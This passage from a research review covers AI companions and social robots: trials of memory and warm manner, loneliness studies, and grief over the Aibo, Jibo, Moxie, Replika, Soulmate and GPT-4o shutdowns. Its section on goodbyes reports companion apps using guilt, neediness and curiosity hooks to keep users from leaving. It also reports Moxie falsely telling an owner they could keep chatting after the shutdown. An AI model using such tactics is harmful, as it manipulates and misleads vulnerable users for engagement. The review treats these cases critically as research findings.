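Memory made no difference to how much people liked the chatbot or how helpful they found it. It had little effect on attachment and none on well-being. But it moved their rating of the chatbot 3 points from tool towards friend, and raised their rating of how conscious AI seemed by 4.5 points. The warm manner moved the same two ratings by 14 and 11 points. In *Tailored to you*, memory also made little difference to closeness.

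No other trial of this length varied both features, so this is the best direct evidence on their relative strength. The warm manner mattered more on these measures. But it combined simulated emotion with jokes, claimed experiences and displays of interest, so the trial, like the comparison between the two versions of Laura, cannot isolate the effect of simulated emotion. The model also had no mood that could last from one day to the next.

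The trial may have understated the effect of memory. Participants chose topics from a set list and had brief conversations for only four weeks, so the chatbot had learned little about them compared with a companion that someone has confided in for two years. But even among the versions without memory, participants rated the warm ones 13 points higher than the cold ones for how well the chatbot remembered them. If a friendly manner alone can make people feel remembered, adding actual memory may change less than designers expect.

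### Replika, word games and a plain chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults to talk to Replika, a commercial companion, or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships.

After one week and after two, the Replika group reported wanting company more than the other group did, but the difference had disappeared by the end. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this greater desire as a wish to connect with other people. The questions were only about whether participants wanted company, support or a person to talk to at that moment, so some may have been thinking of Replika.

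Of the 65 people in each group who replied four weeks after the trial, 40 word-game players had kept playing and 14 Replika users had kept using the app. Six of those 14 were still using it. This is evidence against the idea that most people who try a companion get hooked. It is weaker evidence about people who seek one out, because these participants had not chosen a companion and the researchers had asked them not to tell it anything sensitive. With about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences in loneliness of nearly half a standard deviation or more, so it might have missed a modest benefit or harm.

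People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but they did not score higher on the separate measure of social health. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues (2025) with 149 people. Those encouraged to discuss personal matters with a chatbot became more attached to it but not more dependent on it, which supports treating attachment and dependence as separate outcomes.

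People who already use companions may react differently to a new one. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI, then had 110 of them talk once a week to a chatbot called Study Bot. It was told to be a companion, listen and keep its replies short. It had no designed personality or mood, but it kept everyone's earlier conversations. At first people saw it quite differently from their own companions, but their ratings of the two began to converge from the third week.

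Part of a companion's appeal may therefore come from users' prior expectations. Dropout is another possible explanation. Only 84 people remained in the fourth week, and if those who disliked Study Bot had left, its average ratings would have risen.

Hwang and colleagues also asked users what they thought their own companion could do. The questions covered feelings, such as fear and joy, and what the researchers call agency, which includes planning, remembering and recognising other people's emotions. When they analysed all these beliefs together, only belief in agency consistently predicted the strength of users' one-sided bonds, which resemble those a viewer may have with a television presenter. This hints that seeming to remember and understand may matter more than seeming to feel. But people may also credit a companion with more abilities because they are already fond of it.

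| Study | What the researchers assigned at random | Memory | Simulated emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and topic | Not varied | Varied at most through the engaging voice |
| Kirk and colleagues | Manner, topic and memory | Varied separately | Varied together with other signs of warmth |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | Not separated from the rest of the app | Not separated from the rest of the app |
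| Hwang and colleagues | Nothing | The same for everyone | Not varied |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | Not varied | Not varied |

### Evidence that companions relieve loneliness

Other studies have found that companions make people less lonely. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) draws on an earlier experiment in which 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. It reports that such conversations relieve loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how models respond to users who have become extremely dependent, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Some users also credit a companion with easing suicidal thoughts.

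These findings can be right even though the longer trials found no lasting benefit. One reason is that a conversation may help for an evening without changing how lonely someone feels a month later. The brief lift in mood that Kirk and colleagues recorded fits this pattern. An evening's relief is still worth having, particularly for a housebound person whose family rarely visits.

Another reason is that the longer trials did not specifically recruit lonely people, and people with plenty of friends have little loneliness to relieve. Suppose a warm companion helped one person in ten by half a standard deviation and did nothing for anyone else. The average improvement would be 0.05 standard deviations, small enough to fall within the margin of error around Kirk and colleagues' result. A trial restricted to lonely people could detect the benefit.

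The comparison with human contact also depends on who the human is. A companion chatbot that did as well as a short conversation with a stranger would be useful, but that would not make it a substitute for a close friend.

Relief and dependence can also go together. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a group that Liu and colleagues call "satisfied dependents", who report less loneliness and more problematic use. A trial that measures only loneliness or only dependence can mislead, because it would class these people as either helped by the companion or at risk, when they are both.

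### Companions that answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied one way companion apps hold on to users. People said goodbye to the chatbot instead of just closing the app in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. They did so in more than half of the longest conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to tell an app they are leaving.

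Researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular companion apps. In each of 1,200 conversations, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The companions answered 37% of these goodbyes with one of six manipulative tactics. Some tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?") or said that they existed only for the user. Others tried to arouse curiosity, for example by mentioning a selfie they had just taken, or wrote as though they were physically holding the user back. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that five of the six apps used such tactics.

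The replies came from real apps, but they followed short conversations with a simulated stranger. A companion might answer a long-standing user differently. The audit also doesn't show whether operators asked for these lines or the models learned them in training. Operators earn more when people stay longer, so they have little financial reason to remove the lines.

De Freitas and colleagues tested these replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times, compared with an ordinary farewell. The multiple is so large partly because people normally do very little after saying goodbye. People stayed out of anger at the pressure or curiosity rather than enjoyment, and some of the angry ones were presumably arguing back.

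People resented the replies, which they saw as manipulative, and were more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. Needy and coercive replies provoked the worst reactions. A hook that appeals to curiosity may therefore be more profitable for an operator, since it holds people's attention with less backlash.

These experiments changed what the companion said at a single moment, so they provide causal evidence about an emotional appeal but not about a lasting mood. A curiosity hook need not display any emotion. The experiments also measured responses over minutes rather than weeks. The appeals worked on strangers, as did the Nao robot's pleas not to be switched off. It is still unknown whether someone who had used a companion for two years would keep chatting out of guilt night after night or eventually leave for good.

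### Teenagers' accounts of overreliance

The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Guingrich and Graziano included only adults, but about three quarters of teenagers in the United States have tried an AI companion, according to a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as teenage were correctly labelled.

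The posts describe companions as a comfort and as a place to explore identity or rehearse a difficult conversation. They also describe dependence, trouble at school and less time with friends. Many teenagers knew the companion was artificial but still felt guilty towards it or obliged to it.

Namvarpour and colleagues suggest three reasons why a companion can seem like a real partner in a relationship. It responds to what the user has just said, its memory gives the two of them a shared past, and its recognisable personality, with what look like feelings and intentions of its own, makes it seem like another social being. Persistent memory supports the sense of a shared past, and simulated emotion can contribute to the impression of another social being.

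This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. The researchers searched for posts that mentioned attachment, distress and difficulty stopping, so the collection can't show how common overreliance is among teenagers. They also did not compare teenagers whose companions had a memory with those whose companions did not. The posts are better evidence of which features teenagers connect with overreliance.

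The researchers recommend that users control what a companion remembers and be able to take their data elsewhere. They also want companions to respect the limits users set, since some posts complain of unwanted romantic or sexual role-play. They recommend technical and emotional support for people who want to leave. Some of these aims may conflict. If a teenager can move a companion's memory to another service, she won't lose it when an app closes, but she can also more easily carry on an attachment she is trying to end.

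Trials cannot measure the most serious reported harms. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the lawsuit *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from his offline life before he died by suicide. If one user in 10,000 came to serious harm, a trial with 2,000 participants would probably include no cases, while an app with 20 million users would have about 2,000 cases.

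### Separating reliance from harm

To protect such users, an operator needs to recognise them without treating every affectionate message as a danger. Nguyen and colleagues propose a taxonomy of relational risks for this purpose, which distinguishes how someone relies on a companion from what happens to them as a result. Turning to a companion for comfort is emotional reliance, which they do not regard as a problem in itself. It becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, excludes other people or weakens the user's ability to make her own decisions. Relational harm covers damage to the user's state of mind, to a particular relationship or to her social life more widely.

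Biscuit's owner could rely heavily on her companion for a month while the dog is ill without being harmed. It is a sign of overreliance if she can no longer agree to any treatment until the companion has approved it, and a harm if she has stopped speaking to her sister because she feels the companion understands her better.

Nguyen and colleagues applied the taxonomy to 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, some of them covering many sessions. They left out histories that consisted only of role-play. They found at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 72 of the histories (63%), but such behaviours appeared in only about 10% of the users' messages. Harm was visible in 12 histories (11%), and no single behaviour reliably accompanied it.

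A history counted toward the 63% if it contained even one relevant message, so the figure does not mean that most users were overreliant. Longer histories had more chances to contain such a message. The figure for harm may be too low, since someone who has drifted away from her friends may never mention it to the chatbot. The donors were volunteers from among the people Hwang and colleagues had surveyed, so neither percentage is a good estimate for users in general.

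The distinction is still useful, and it suggests how an operator might respond. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that operators act on patterns that recur and reinforce each other, with stronger measures as the risk grows, rather than interrupt a user over one needy message. Open language models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up, but so few people showed some of the behaviours that the result may not hold for others. Detection would also require software to monitor users' most private conversations over long periods. The researchers ran their models on their own machines to avoid sending the conversations to an outside company.

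## Aibo, Jibo and Moxie: grief when robots stopped working

Unlike people in the chatbot trials, owners of commercial robots usually don't know from the start when their access will end. By 2014 Sony had stopped repairing its first Aibo robot dogs. In 2019 the home robot Jibo told its owners that its servers were closing, and in December 2024 the maker of Moxie, a robot for children, announced that it was going out of business. Some owners of each robot mourned it, even the early Aibo, which stored very little about its owner.

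### A robot dog with no spare parts

Sony began selling Aibo, a robot dog, in 1999. It wagged its tail and danced, and later models spoke. Its software also simulated a mood that changed with recent events. According to *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?*, an Aibo would probably offer its paw to someone who reached out a hand, but it might hesitate or ignore them, depending on its mood and past experience. Owners could reinforce behaviour they liked, so each dog developed its own habits. Aibo therefore had a kind of memory that changed how it acted but kept no record of the owner's life.

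For *Hardware companions?* (2003), Friedman, Kahn and Hagman analysed 6,438 posts from online Aibo forums. They found that 75% of participants wrote about the robot dog as a piece of technology, 60% attributed mental states to it and 59% described a social rapport with it. At least 35% must therefore have attributed mental states to a dog they also described as technology. Few wrote that it deserved respect or had rights. The study shows how enthusiasts felt about Aibos that still worked, and forum members were probably fonder of the dog than the average buyer.

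By 2014 Sony had run out of spare parts for its Aibo robot dogs and closed their repair service, which it called a clinic, according to *Japan's Robots*. Dogs that still worked could be lost the next time a joint broke. National Geographic's *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* describes owners sharing care tips. A-Fun, a company run by former Sony employee Nobuyuki Norimatsu, repaired products that Sony no longer supported, and it began accepting the dogs. By early 2015 more than 180 were on its waiting list.

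A-Fun could get genuine parts only from other Aibos, so it needed owners to give up dogs that were beyond repair. Before taking any parts, it held a funeral at Kofukuji, a 450-year-old Buddhist temple east of Tokyo. A January 2015 service was for 19 dogs. Norimatsu told The Jakarta Post (2018) that he wanted to return the souls to the owners and leave a machine whose parts he could use. In a letter, one owner described being in tears over the decision to say goodbye and added, "Please help other AIBOs."

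The ceremony probably made it easier for owners to hand over an Aibo for parts without feeling that they had scrapped it. It doesn't show that they mistook Aibo for a living animal, because the priest, Bungen Oi, said that all things have a bit of soul, and on that view a machine can have a funeral without being alive. The letters are good evidence that some owners were sad, but nobody counted how many others put a broken Aibo in a cupboard or threw it away.

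The hospital vocabulary around these robots is also ambiguous. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) summarises interviews by Kamino and colleagues in which owners called repairs "treatment" and "hospitalization". Robot companies send owners progress reports during a repair and offer funerals if it fails. Owners may use such words because they see the robot as a patient, but Sony had been calling its repair shop a clinic for years, and customers tend to pick up a company's terms.

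### The second Aibo

Sony brought Aibo back in 2018 with a model that connects to a cloud service. In June 2026 it said it would stop selling the dog in Japan once stocks ran out. The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026) reports that this time Sony promised to keep supplying parts and repairs. Some fans were upset even though no dog had stopped working. La Télé's *Sony met fin à la vente du chien robot aibo au Japon* (2026) quotes one who was in shock and had to be careful not to let the news disrupt daily life. Another suggested that Sony make the next one half the size and shaped like a cat.

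The newer Aibo remembers its owner's face and its surroundings. By November 2026 it had sold out, and Sony was repairing donated robots and placing them in hospitals. In ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026), the Sony official in charge says owners feel as though they are sending off their own child. He has an interest in saying so, but the donation programme gives people who can no longer keep an Aibo an alternative to throwing it away.

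### Jibo's farewell

Jibo's makers gave it a personality too. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) reports that the robot danced, apologised and seemed to suffer from nerves, and that it did not really know its owners. In March 2019 Jibo told them that the servers it relied on would soon be turned off. It thanked them for having it around, said "I've really enjoyed our time together" and did a last dance. Someone at the company had to write those lines, which presented a business decision as a personal goodbye.

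One owner, a mother named White, had found Jibo annoying. It played word games with her children but also interrupted her conference calls, and she and her husband were thinking of moving it to an empty guest room. "My heart broke," she told the Taipei Times (2019) after the news came. She compared Jibo to a husband's irritating dog that you find you loved all along. A satisfaction survey a month earlier would have recorded her irritation. Kirk and colleagues' trial likewise found that how much people like a chatbot can differ from how sad they are to lose it. But White was speaking after the farewell message, which may have produced some of what she felt.

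Another owner, named Williams, took it more calmly. In a press interview quoted in *I want to say I've really enjoyed our time together* (2019), an online discussion, he said he "didn't cry or anything" but had expected a product to last.

Jibo seems to have come back for a time, judging by the title of a blog post by the robot researcher Christoph Bartneck, "Jibo is dead (again)." A note above a reprint of DeGeurin's *'I love you… goodbye'* (2024), an article about Moxie, quotes the title.

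### What people posted about Jibo

In *Death of a Robot* (2020), Carter, Reig and colleagues compared Twitter posts about the end of Jibo with posts about two other robots, three celebrities who had died, three famous animals and the fire at Notre-Dame. They downloaded up to 5,000 original posts per topic from the week after the news, and found 192 about Jibo.

Most of those posts did not treat Jibo as a dead friend. Versions of "R.I.P." appeared in under 5% of them, compared with 51% to 72% of posts about the people and animals. The word "you" referred to Jibo in only 8 of the 36 cases the researchers checked. The most distinctive words in the posts included "sad" and "death", but also "server" and "liability".

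Carter and colleagues then removed names and other giveaway details from a sample of posts on each topic and asked 354 people to guess what each post was about. People guessed "a human" 45% of the time for Jibo posts, more often than they guessed a robot or an object, and 54% of the time for posts about Notre-Dame, a cathedral. The researchers take the Jibo result as a sign that people mourn robots in much the same language as living things. But almost any sad sentence sounds as if it is about a person once the name is removed, so the test is weak evidence of how people saw Jibo.

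The Mars rover Opportunity, which NASA declared lost in February 2019, drew far more mourning. It had no social abilities, and few of the people posting could ever have seen it, but in nearly three quarters of the posts that used "you", people were addressing the rover. One person imagined its twin, Spirit, waiting for it across a "Space Rainbow Bridge". *How do we feel when a robot dies?* (2019) found a strong negative reaction on Twitter after vandals destroyed hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot. Hardly any of these people had lost a robot of their own. Their sadness may have been sincere, but public mourning depends heavily on fame, and some of it is affectionate play.

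The Twitter study had no access to private messages, and it did not establish which posters owned a Jibo. Carter and colleagues suspect that most posters already knew a lot about robots. If White never posted her reaction, it would not have been in the data.

### Moxie's last weeks

Embodied, an American company, released Moxie in 2020 for children aged about 5 to 10. The robot stood 15 inches tall, spoke in a boy's voice and had an animated face that showed emotions. Fortune (2021) reports that Moxie could remember people, places and things, and that robots in the first batch cost nearly $1,500 each, with a subscription of about $40 a month after the first year. By 2024 the robot cost $799. Embodied's chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, told The Robot Report that Moxie's emotional speech and expressions were meant "to create deeper bonds". Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* points out that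 the robot stopped working if parents withdrew consent to its data collection.

In early December 2024 Embodied told customers that it was shutting down after an investor withdrew. A language model on remote servers produced Moxie's conversation, so the robot could not work without those servers. Embodied warned in its *Closing FAQs* that Moxie would probably stop working within days. The company offered no refunds, but said that if it sold its assets it would try to prioritize people who had bought a Moxie in the past 30 days. It also provided a letter to help parents explain the news, signed by the Global Robotics Lab, the fictional laboratory in Moxie's backstory. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) observed that parents had lost several hundred dollars and now also had to tell their children that a companion was, in effect, dying.

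DeGeurin's article, first published in Popular Science, describes videos of crying children and angry demands for refunds. In one video, an owner named Heather asks Moxie whether she should keep it on her shelf after the shutdown. Moxie replies that this would be nice, because then they could keep chatting. This was false, and presumably nobody had checked what the model would tell people about the shutdown. When Heather says she loves it, the robot says it loves her too, smiles, and asks for a special memory to share before they say goodbye.

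Embodied said in the same FAQs that nobody could replicate Moxie's cloud services locally. A few weeks later it released OpenMoxie, software that let owners do much the same thing from a home computer. In its *OpenMoxie Release*, the company told owners to install an update before the servers closed, which would happen by 30 January 2025. It offered no technical support and directed questions to a Reddit forum. *What Happens When Robots Die?* reports that many owners missed the update, and that without the servers a Moxie could do little more than blink.

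Embodied could not promise a shutdown date, so families could not plan a last conversation, and some children may have said goodbye weeks before Moxie stopped working. The delay before the shutdown left time to build OpenMoxie, but OpenMoxie mostly helped parents who were comfortable installing server software.

### Who saw the children cry

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, searched three video platforms in August 2025 for videos about the Moxie shutdown. They got 280 results, of which 11 were distinct videos about the event. From these they chose four clips of distressed children and showed them to 72 American adults.

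Most participants blamed several parties, most often the company. Many wanted robots that keep some basic functions after the maker closes, and one objected that Embodied had chosen to "more or less simulate death". Participants were almost evenly divided on whether companies should have to keep such a robot running. Opponents asked who would pay once the company was bankrupt, or thought the attachment was unhealthy. Some parents compared the shutdown to losing a pet and thought children could learn from it.

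These views come from people who had just watched four minutes of children in tears, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not survey the families affected. The visible evidence is also narrow. Moxie had reached tens of thousands of American families, but eight months later the researchers found only 11 videos. Others may have been private, deleted or worded differently. Parents are also more likely to film a sobbing child than one who isn't upset, and a viewer can't tell how the sobbing child felt a week later.

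Grief can also be underreported. One of the 72 participants asked what kind of parent would buy such a robot, and people who expect that reaction may keep their sadness to themselves. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) calls this disenfranchised grief, meaning grief that other people don't accept as legitimate. The Aibo funerals are an exception, because a temple publicly acknowledged the loss.

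A study that takes a robot away from randomly chosen families avoids both problems. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) did this with autistic children who already had a robot called Qrobot at home. In one half of the design, one group carried on as usual while parents in the other put the robot out of sight for the rest of the study. Parents who put it away commonly reported more shared activities such as reading (11 mentions) and more time with tablets and television (9). These reports suggest what fills the gap, and the sample did not depend on who chose to post. Putting the robot away is still a milder event than a shutdown, because families could bring it out again.

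### How much of it was grief

None of these studies could show that an owner had a grief disorder. The American definition of prolonged grief disorder excludes machines and requires at least a year since the death for adults, or six months for children. The interviews and posts come mostly from the first days or weeks, and none of the researchers gave owners a grief questionnaire. Ordinary grief doesn't need a diagnosis, though, and White's heartbreak and the letters to the temple sound like it, at least for a short time.

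*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* calls the grief after such losses comparable to bereavement. It argues that when a company shuts down a companion, the loss is abrupt and unannounced, with no illness beforehand and no possibility of reunion. That describes these three robots poorly, though it may fit some chatbots better. Aibos wore out one by one over years, and A-Fun repaired some of them. Owners of Jibo and Moxie received notice, and both robots returned in some form.

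Anger over money is easier to separate from grief, because people also feel it about products they aren't attached to. DeGeurin mentions Car Thing, a small device for playing Spotify in a car. When Spotify ended support for it, customers sued, complaining that the company had sold them something about to become obsolete. Many Moxie owners made the same complaint when they demanded refunds. A parent can be furious about the $799 and also sad for the child, so a count of angry posts would miss the sadness.

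What people are willing to give up for a robot is better evidence of attachment than what they write about it. Waiting months for a robot dog to be repaired takes more commitment than posting "R.I.P." But this evidence is imperfect too. Some Moxie parents offered to pay subscriptions far above anything Embodied had considered, which could mean a strong bond or just that $40 a month seemed better than a $799 robot that no longer worked. Funerals are even harder to interpret, because people attend them out of custom as well as sorrow, and an owner who finds the ceremony comforting may not have been grieving deeply before it.

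### What a body adds

Yang and colleagues write that physical robots create stronger bonds than chatbots do. Aibo, Jibo and Moxie can't be used to test this, because all three had bodies. Users have also grieved for chatbots, so grief doesn't require a body. A body doesn't seem to be enough, either. Carter and colleagues cite a comparison of online forums in which people described Aibo in far more humanlike terms than the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which also moves around the house.

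Movement affects how people interpret a shutdown, even after little contact. Oberlender and Erel had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm, which had no face, voice or memory of them, leaned in and nodded as if interested. Each student then switched the arm off. For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, as is usual, and most described the result as if the robot had died. For the others, the arm folded slowly inward before losing power, and most said it had gone to sleep.

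The slower ending might spare people some discomfort, but students who saw it also rated the arm as more lifelike. A designer who makes a companion robot fall asleep gracefully every night could therefore be making the final shutdown harder for its owner. The students spent only two minutes with the arm, which is too short to show whether this happens.

A robot's body matters most for what owners can do with it afterwards. They can repair the robot, use its parts in another, find it a new home or keep it on a shelf. Yang and colleagues describe a four-year study in which 18 of 19 families kept a reading robot after their children had outgrown it. Some still charged it and displayed it somewhere meaningful to them. A robot on a shelf can be a comforting memento, but it can also leave a child unsure whether her friend has gone. This uncertainty is close to what *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026)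 calls ambiguous loss, a term from grief psychology for a loss without a clear ending.

### Mourning a robot that remembered little

The early Aibo shows that people can mourn a robot that knows almost nothing about them. By 2014 some owners had lived with their robot dogs for up to fifteen years, and their own memories of that time could sustain the attachment without the robot keeping a record. Aibo's learned habits may have helped by making one dog different from another, but those habits reflected what an owner had rewarded rather than stored personal information such as her worries.

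Memory may still make a difference. Moxie could remember the most about its users, and its shutdown produced the most visible distress. But it also had the youngest users, the most fluent conversation, and parents ready to film their children's reactions. Jibo's shutdown included a scripted farewell, and Aibo's owners lived in a country where a temple was willing to hold funerals for the robots. Because the cases differ in so many ways, we can't tell from them how much memory added to the loss.

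These cases can't show whether simulated emotion matters more than memory, because all three robots displayed feelings and there is no household robot among them that didn't. People also mourned Opportunity, a Mars rover that displayed no feelings, but they had mostly followed it in the news and it was not part of their daily lives, so it is a poor comparison.

Memory changes what counts as getting a robot back. A-Fun could give an Aibo new joints and return a dog its owner recognised. Embodied said that when it dissolved it would delete all personal data, or pass the data to a buyer if it found one. Deletion protects children whose private conversations the company had recorded, but a family who got OpenMoxie running might then have a robot with the same face and voice that had to ask the child's name.

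## Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o: grief over changed or deleted companions

Many Replika users in 2023 and ChatGPT users in 2025 had companions that, unlike a revived Moxie, still had a record of their users but no longer talked as before. Users of a third app, Soulmate, lost both the record and the personality when it closed in 2023. Comparing the three cases gives some evidence on whether people mourn the record of a shared past or the personality they knew.

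### Replika after February 2023

About half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion, and subscribers could engage in erotic role-play with it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how that changed. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let anyone who had signed up before February restore their old companion.

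The companions stayed online throughout, and De Freitas and colleagues report no deletion of stored memories. But the change affected more than erotic role-play. Some users on free accounts, who had never had that feature, also complained that their companion's personality was different. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, trigger words now set off scripted replies that sounded corporate and sometimes legal. Users described their companions as "lobotomized".

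De Freitas and colleagues use the term "identity discontinuity" for a user's perception that an updated companion is no longer the same individual. They argue that people can trust and bond with a companion only if they feel they know who it is and how it will react. The idea comes from research on how people judge other people, which found that a change in someone's morality or personality made them seem like a different person more than memory loss did. People judged relatives with degenerative brain diseases in a similar way. If the same holds for chatbots, a change in manner should disturb users more than a few forgotten facts.

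### What Replika users posted

To measure the reaction, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 Reddit posts by 3,784 people from January and February 2023. Software classified each post by emotion and by whether it was positive or negative.

| Posts on Replika forums | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
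| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts with the word "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The daily share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points after 3 February. It fell by 1 point around the same date in 2022 and by 4 points after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the time of year nor the usual complaints about updates can explain the rise. Angry posts on a forum attract more angry posts, and these comparisons don't separate that effect from the effect of the update itself.

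The researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled as sad. Only 65 were openly sad, so the automated labels are only a rough guide. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described the companion as completely lost, which is hard to read as a complaint about a missing feature.

Posts asking for refunds were about five times as common as posts with mental health terms. De Freitas and colleagues classify refund requests as devaluation, the normal response to a product that has got worse. We can't conclude from this ratio that anger outweighed grief, because nearly everyone who wants a refund uses that word, while people express grief in many ways.

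### Testing a change of manner

In an experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some imagined that the companion turned cold and rejected them but was otherwise unchanged, and others imagined no change. Half of each group read that they could go back to the earlier version. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would mourn the original companion.

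| Imagined update | Mourning with no way back | Mourning with a way back |
|---|---|---|
| The companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |
| Nothing changes | 8 | 16 |

The cold companion was otherwise unchanged, so these ratings measure reactions to its manner rather than its memory. The option to go back reduced mourning, but it remained well above the level among people who had imagined no change. Among those people, the option raised mourning slightly, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change.

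In another experiment, 302 users imagined an improved companion. Some imagined that it understood language better, while others imagined that it could now talk to thousands more people and was in love with over 600 of them.

| Imagined update | Sense that the companion is not the same | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 18 | 14 |
| Better at language | 46 | 21 |
| In love with many other users | 57 | 40 |

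De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people mourn because they perceive a different identity, but their results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. When an update improved the companion's language, it seemed much less like the same individual, but mourning rose by only 7 points. Mourning rose much more when the update also damaged the relationship. A user may accept that her companion has changed, as friends do, and grieve mainly if it no longer seems to care about her in particular.

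These are predictions about an imaginary event, and people often misjudge how strongly a loss will affect them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, describes the same team's survey of Replika users who had just been through the real update. Those who saw more of a change in their companion's identity reported more mourning and worse mental health. The survey can't establish cause, because people who are already distressed may be more likely to see such a change.

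### Soulmate's last week

Soulmate shut down completely. Its users learned at the end of September 2023 that they had about a week left with their companions, Al-Sibai reported in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Jaime Banks of Syracuse University saw users discussing the closure online and got ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American.

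For *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Banks asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most described the loss as a death, some literally and others metaphorically. Syracuse University reports that a few were merely disappointed, while others were deeply distraught and relied on other users for support. *"Death" of a Chatbot* reports that users held digital funerals, much as Aibo's owners had held real ones.

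Most of the 58 Soulmate users coped by saving their companion's persona and recreating it on another platform, often planning the move with the companion. Their responses depended partly on what they thought a companion was. According to Lai's (2026) summary in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, people who saw the companion as portable, such as an idea or a body of data, tried to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who thought it existed only inside Soulmate grieved for an irreversible death.

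The shutdown took away memory, manner and service together, so users' sadness alone doesn't show which of them they missed. Their attempts to save their companions are more informative. Someone who copies a persona to another app believes that the character matters and can survive a change of company and underlying model. But a saved persona may include shared history as well as character traits, so even these attempts don't cleanly separate memory from manner. The 58 participants also answered within days of the closure, so the study doesn't show how long their grief lasted.

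### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

GPT-4o was one of the language models behind ChatGPT, and many users liked its warm manner. On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Days later OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT for good, and it did so on 13 February. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, software developers could still use the model through the company's programming interface.

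Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first described the protesters as wanting a "yes man", but later admitted that it had been a mistake to withdraw models suddenly when people depended on them for their work. In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed time to move creative work to newer models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and style. It added that newer models by then had better personalities and let users adjust their warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

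That percentage may understate demand, because the total probably includes people on free accounts, who could not choose GPT-4o. Even a tenth of a percent is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. Fortune (2026) reported that when Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before the retirement, the hosts were receiving thousands of messages about the model. He said relationships with chatbots were no longer an abstract concern.

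ChatGPT stores saved memories outside the model, so people whom OpenAI moved to GPT-5 still had their history, and the new model could use the same saved facts. But they lost the way GPT-4o wrote to them. One user, who called a companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another said that having to use a new model was "like meeting a new person".

Lai studied the protest by analyzing 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal bond with the model, and 13% said the user relied on it for work or other tasks. Each figure includes the 6% of posts that did both. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the study's categories. The percentages don't describe ChatGPT users in general, because all the posts came from 381 accounts and people who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag.

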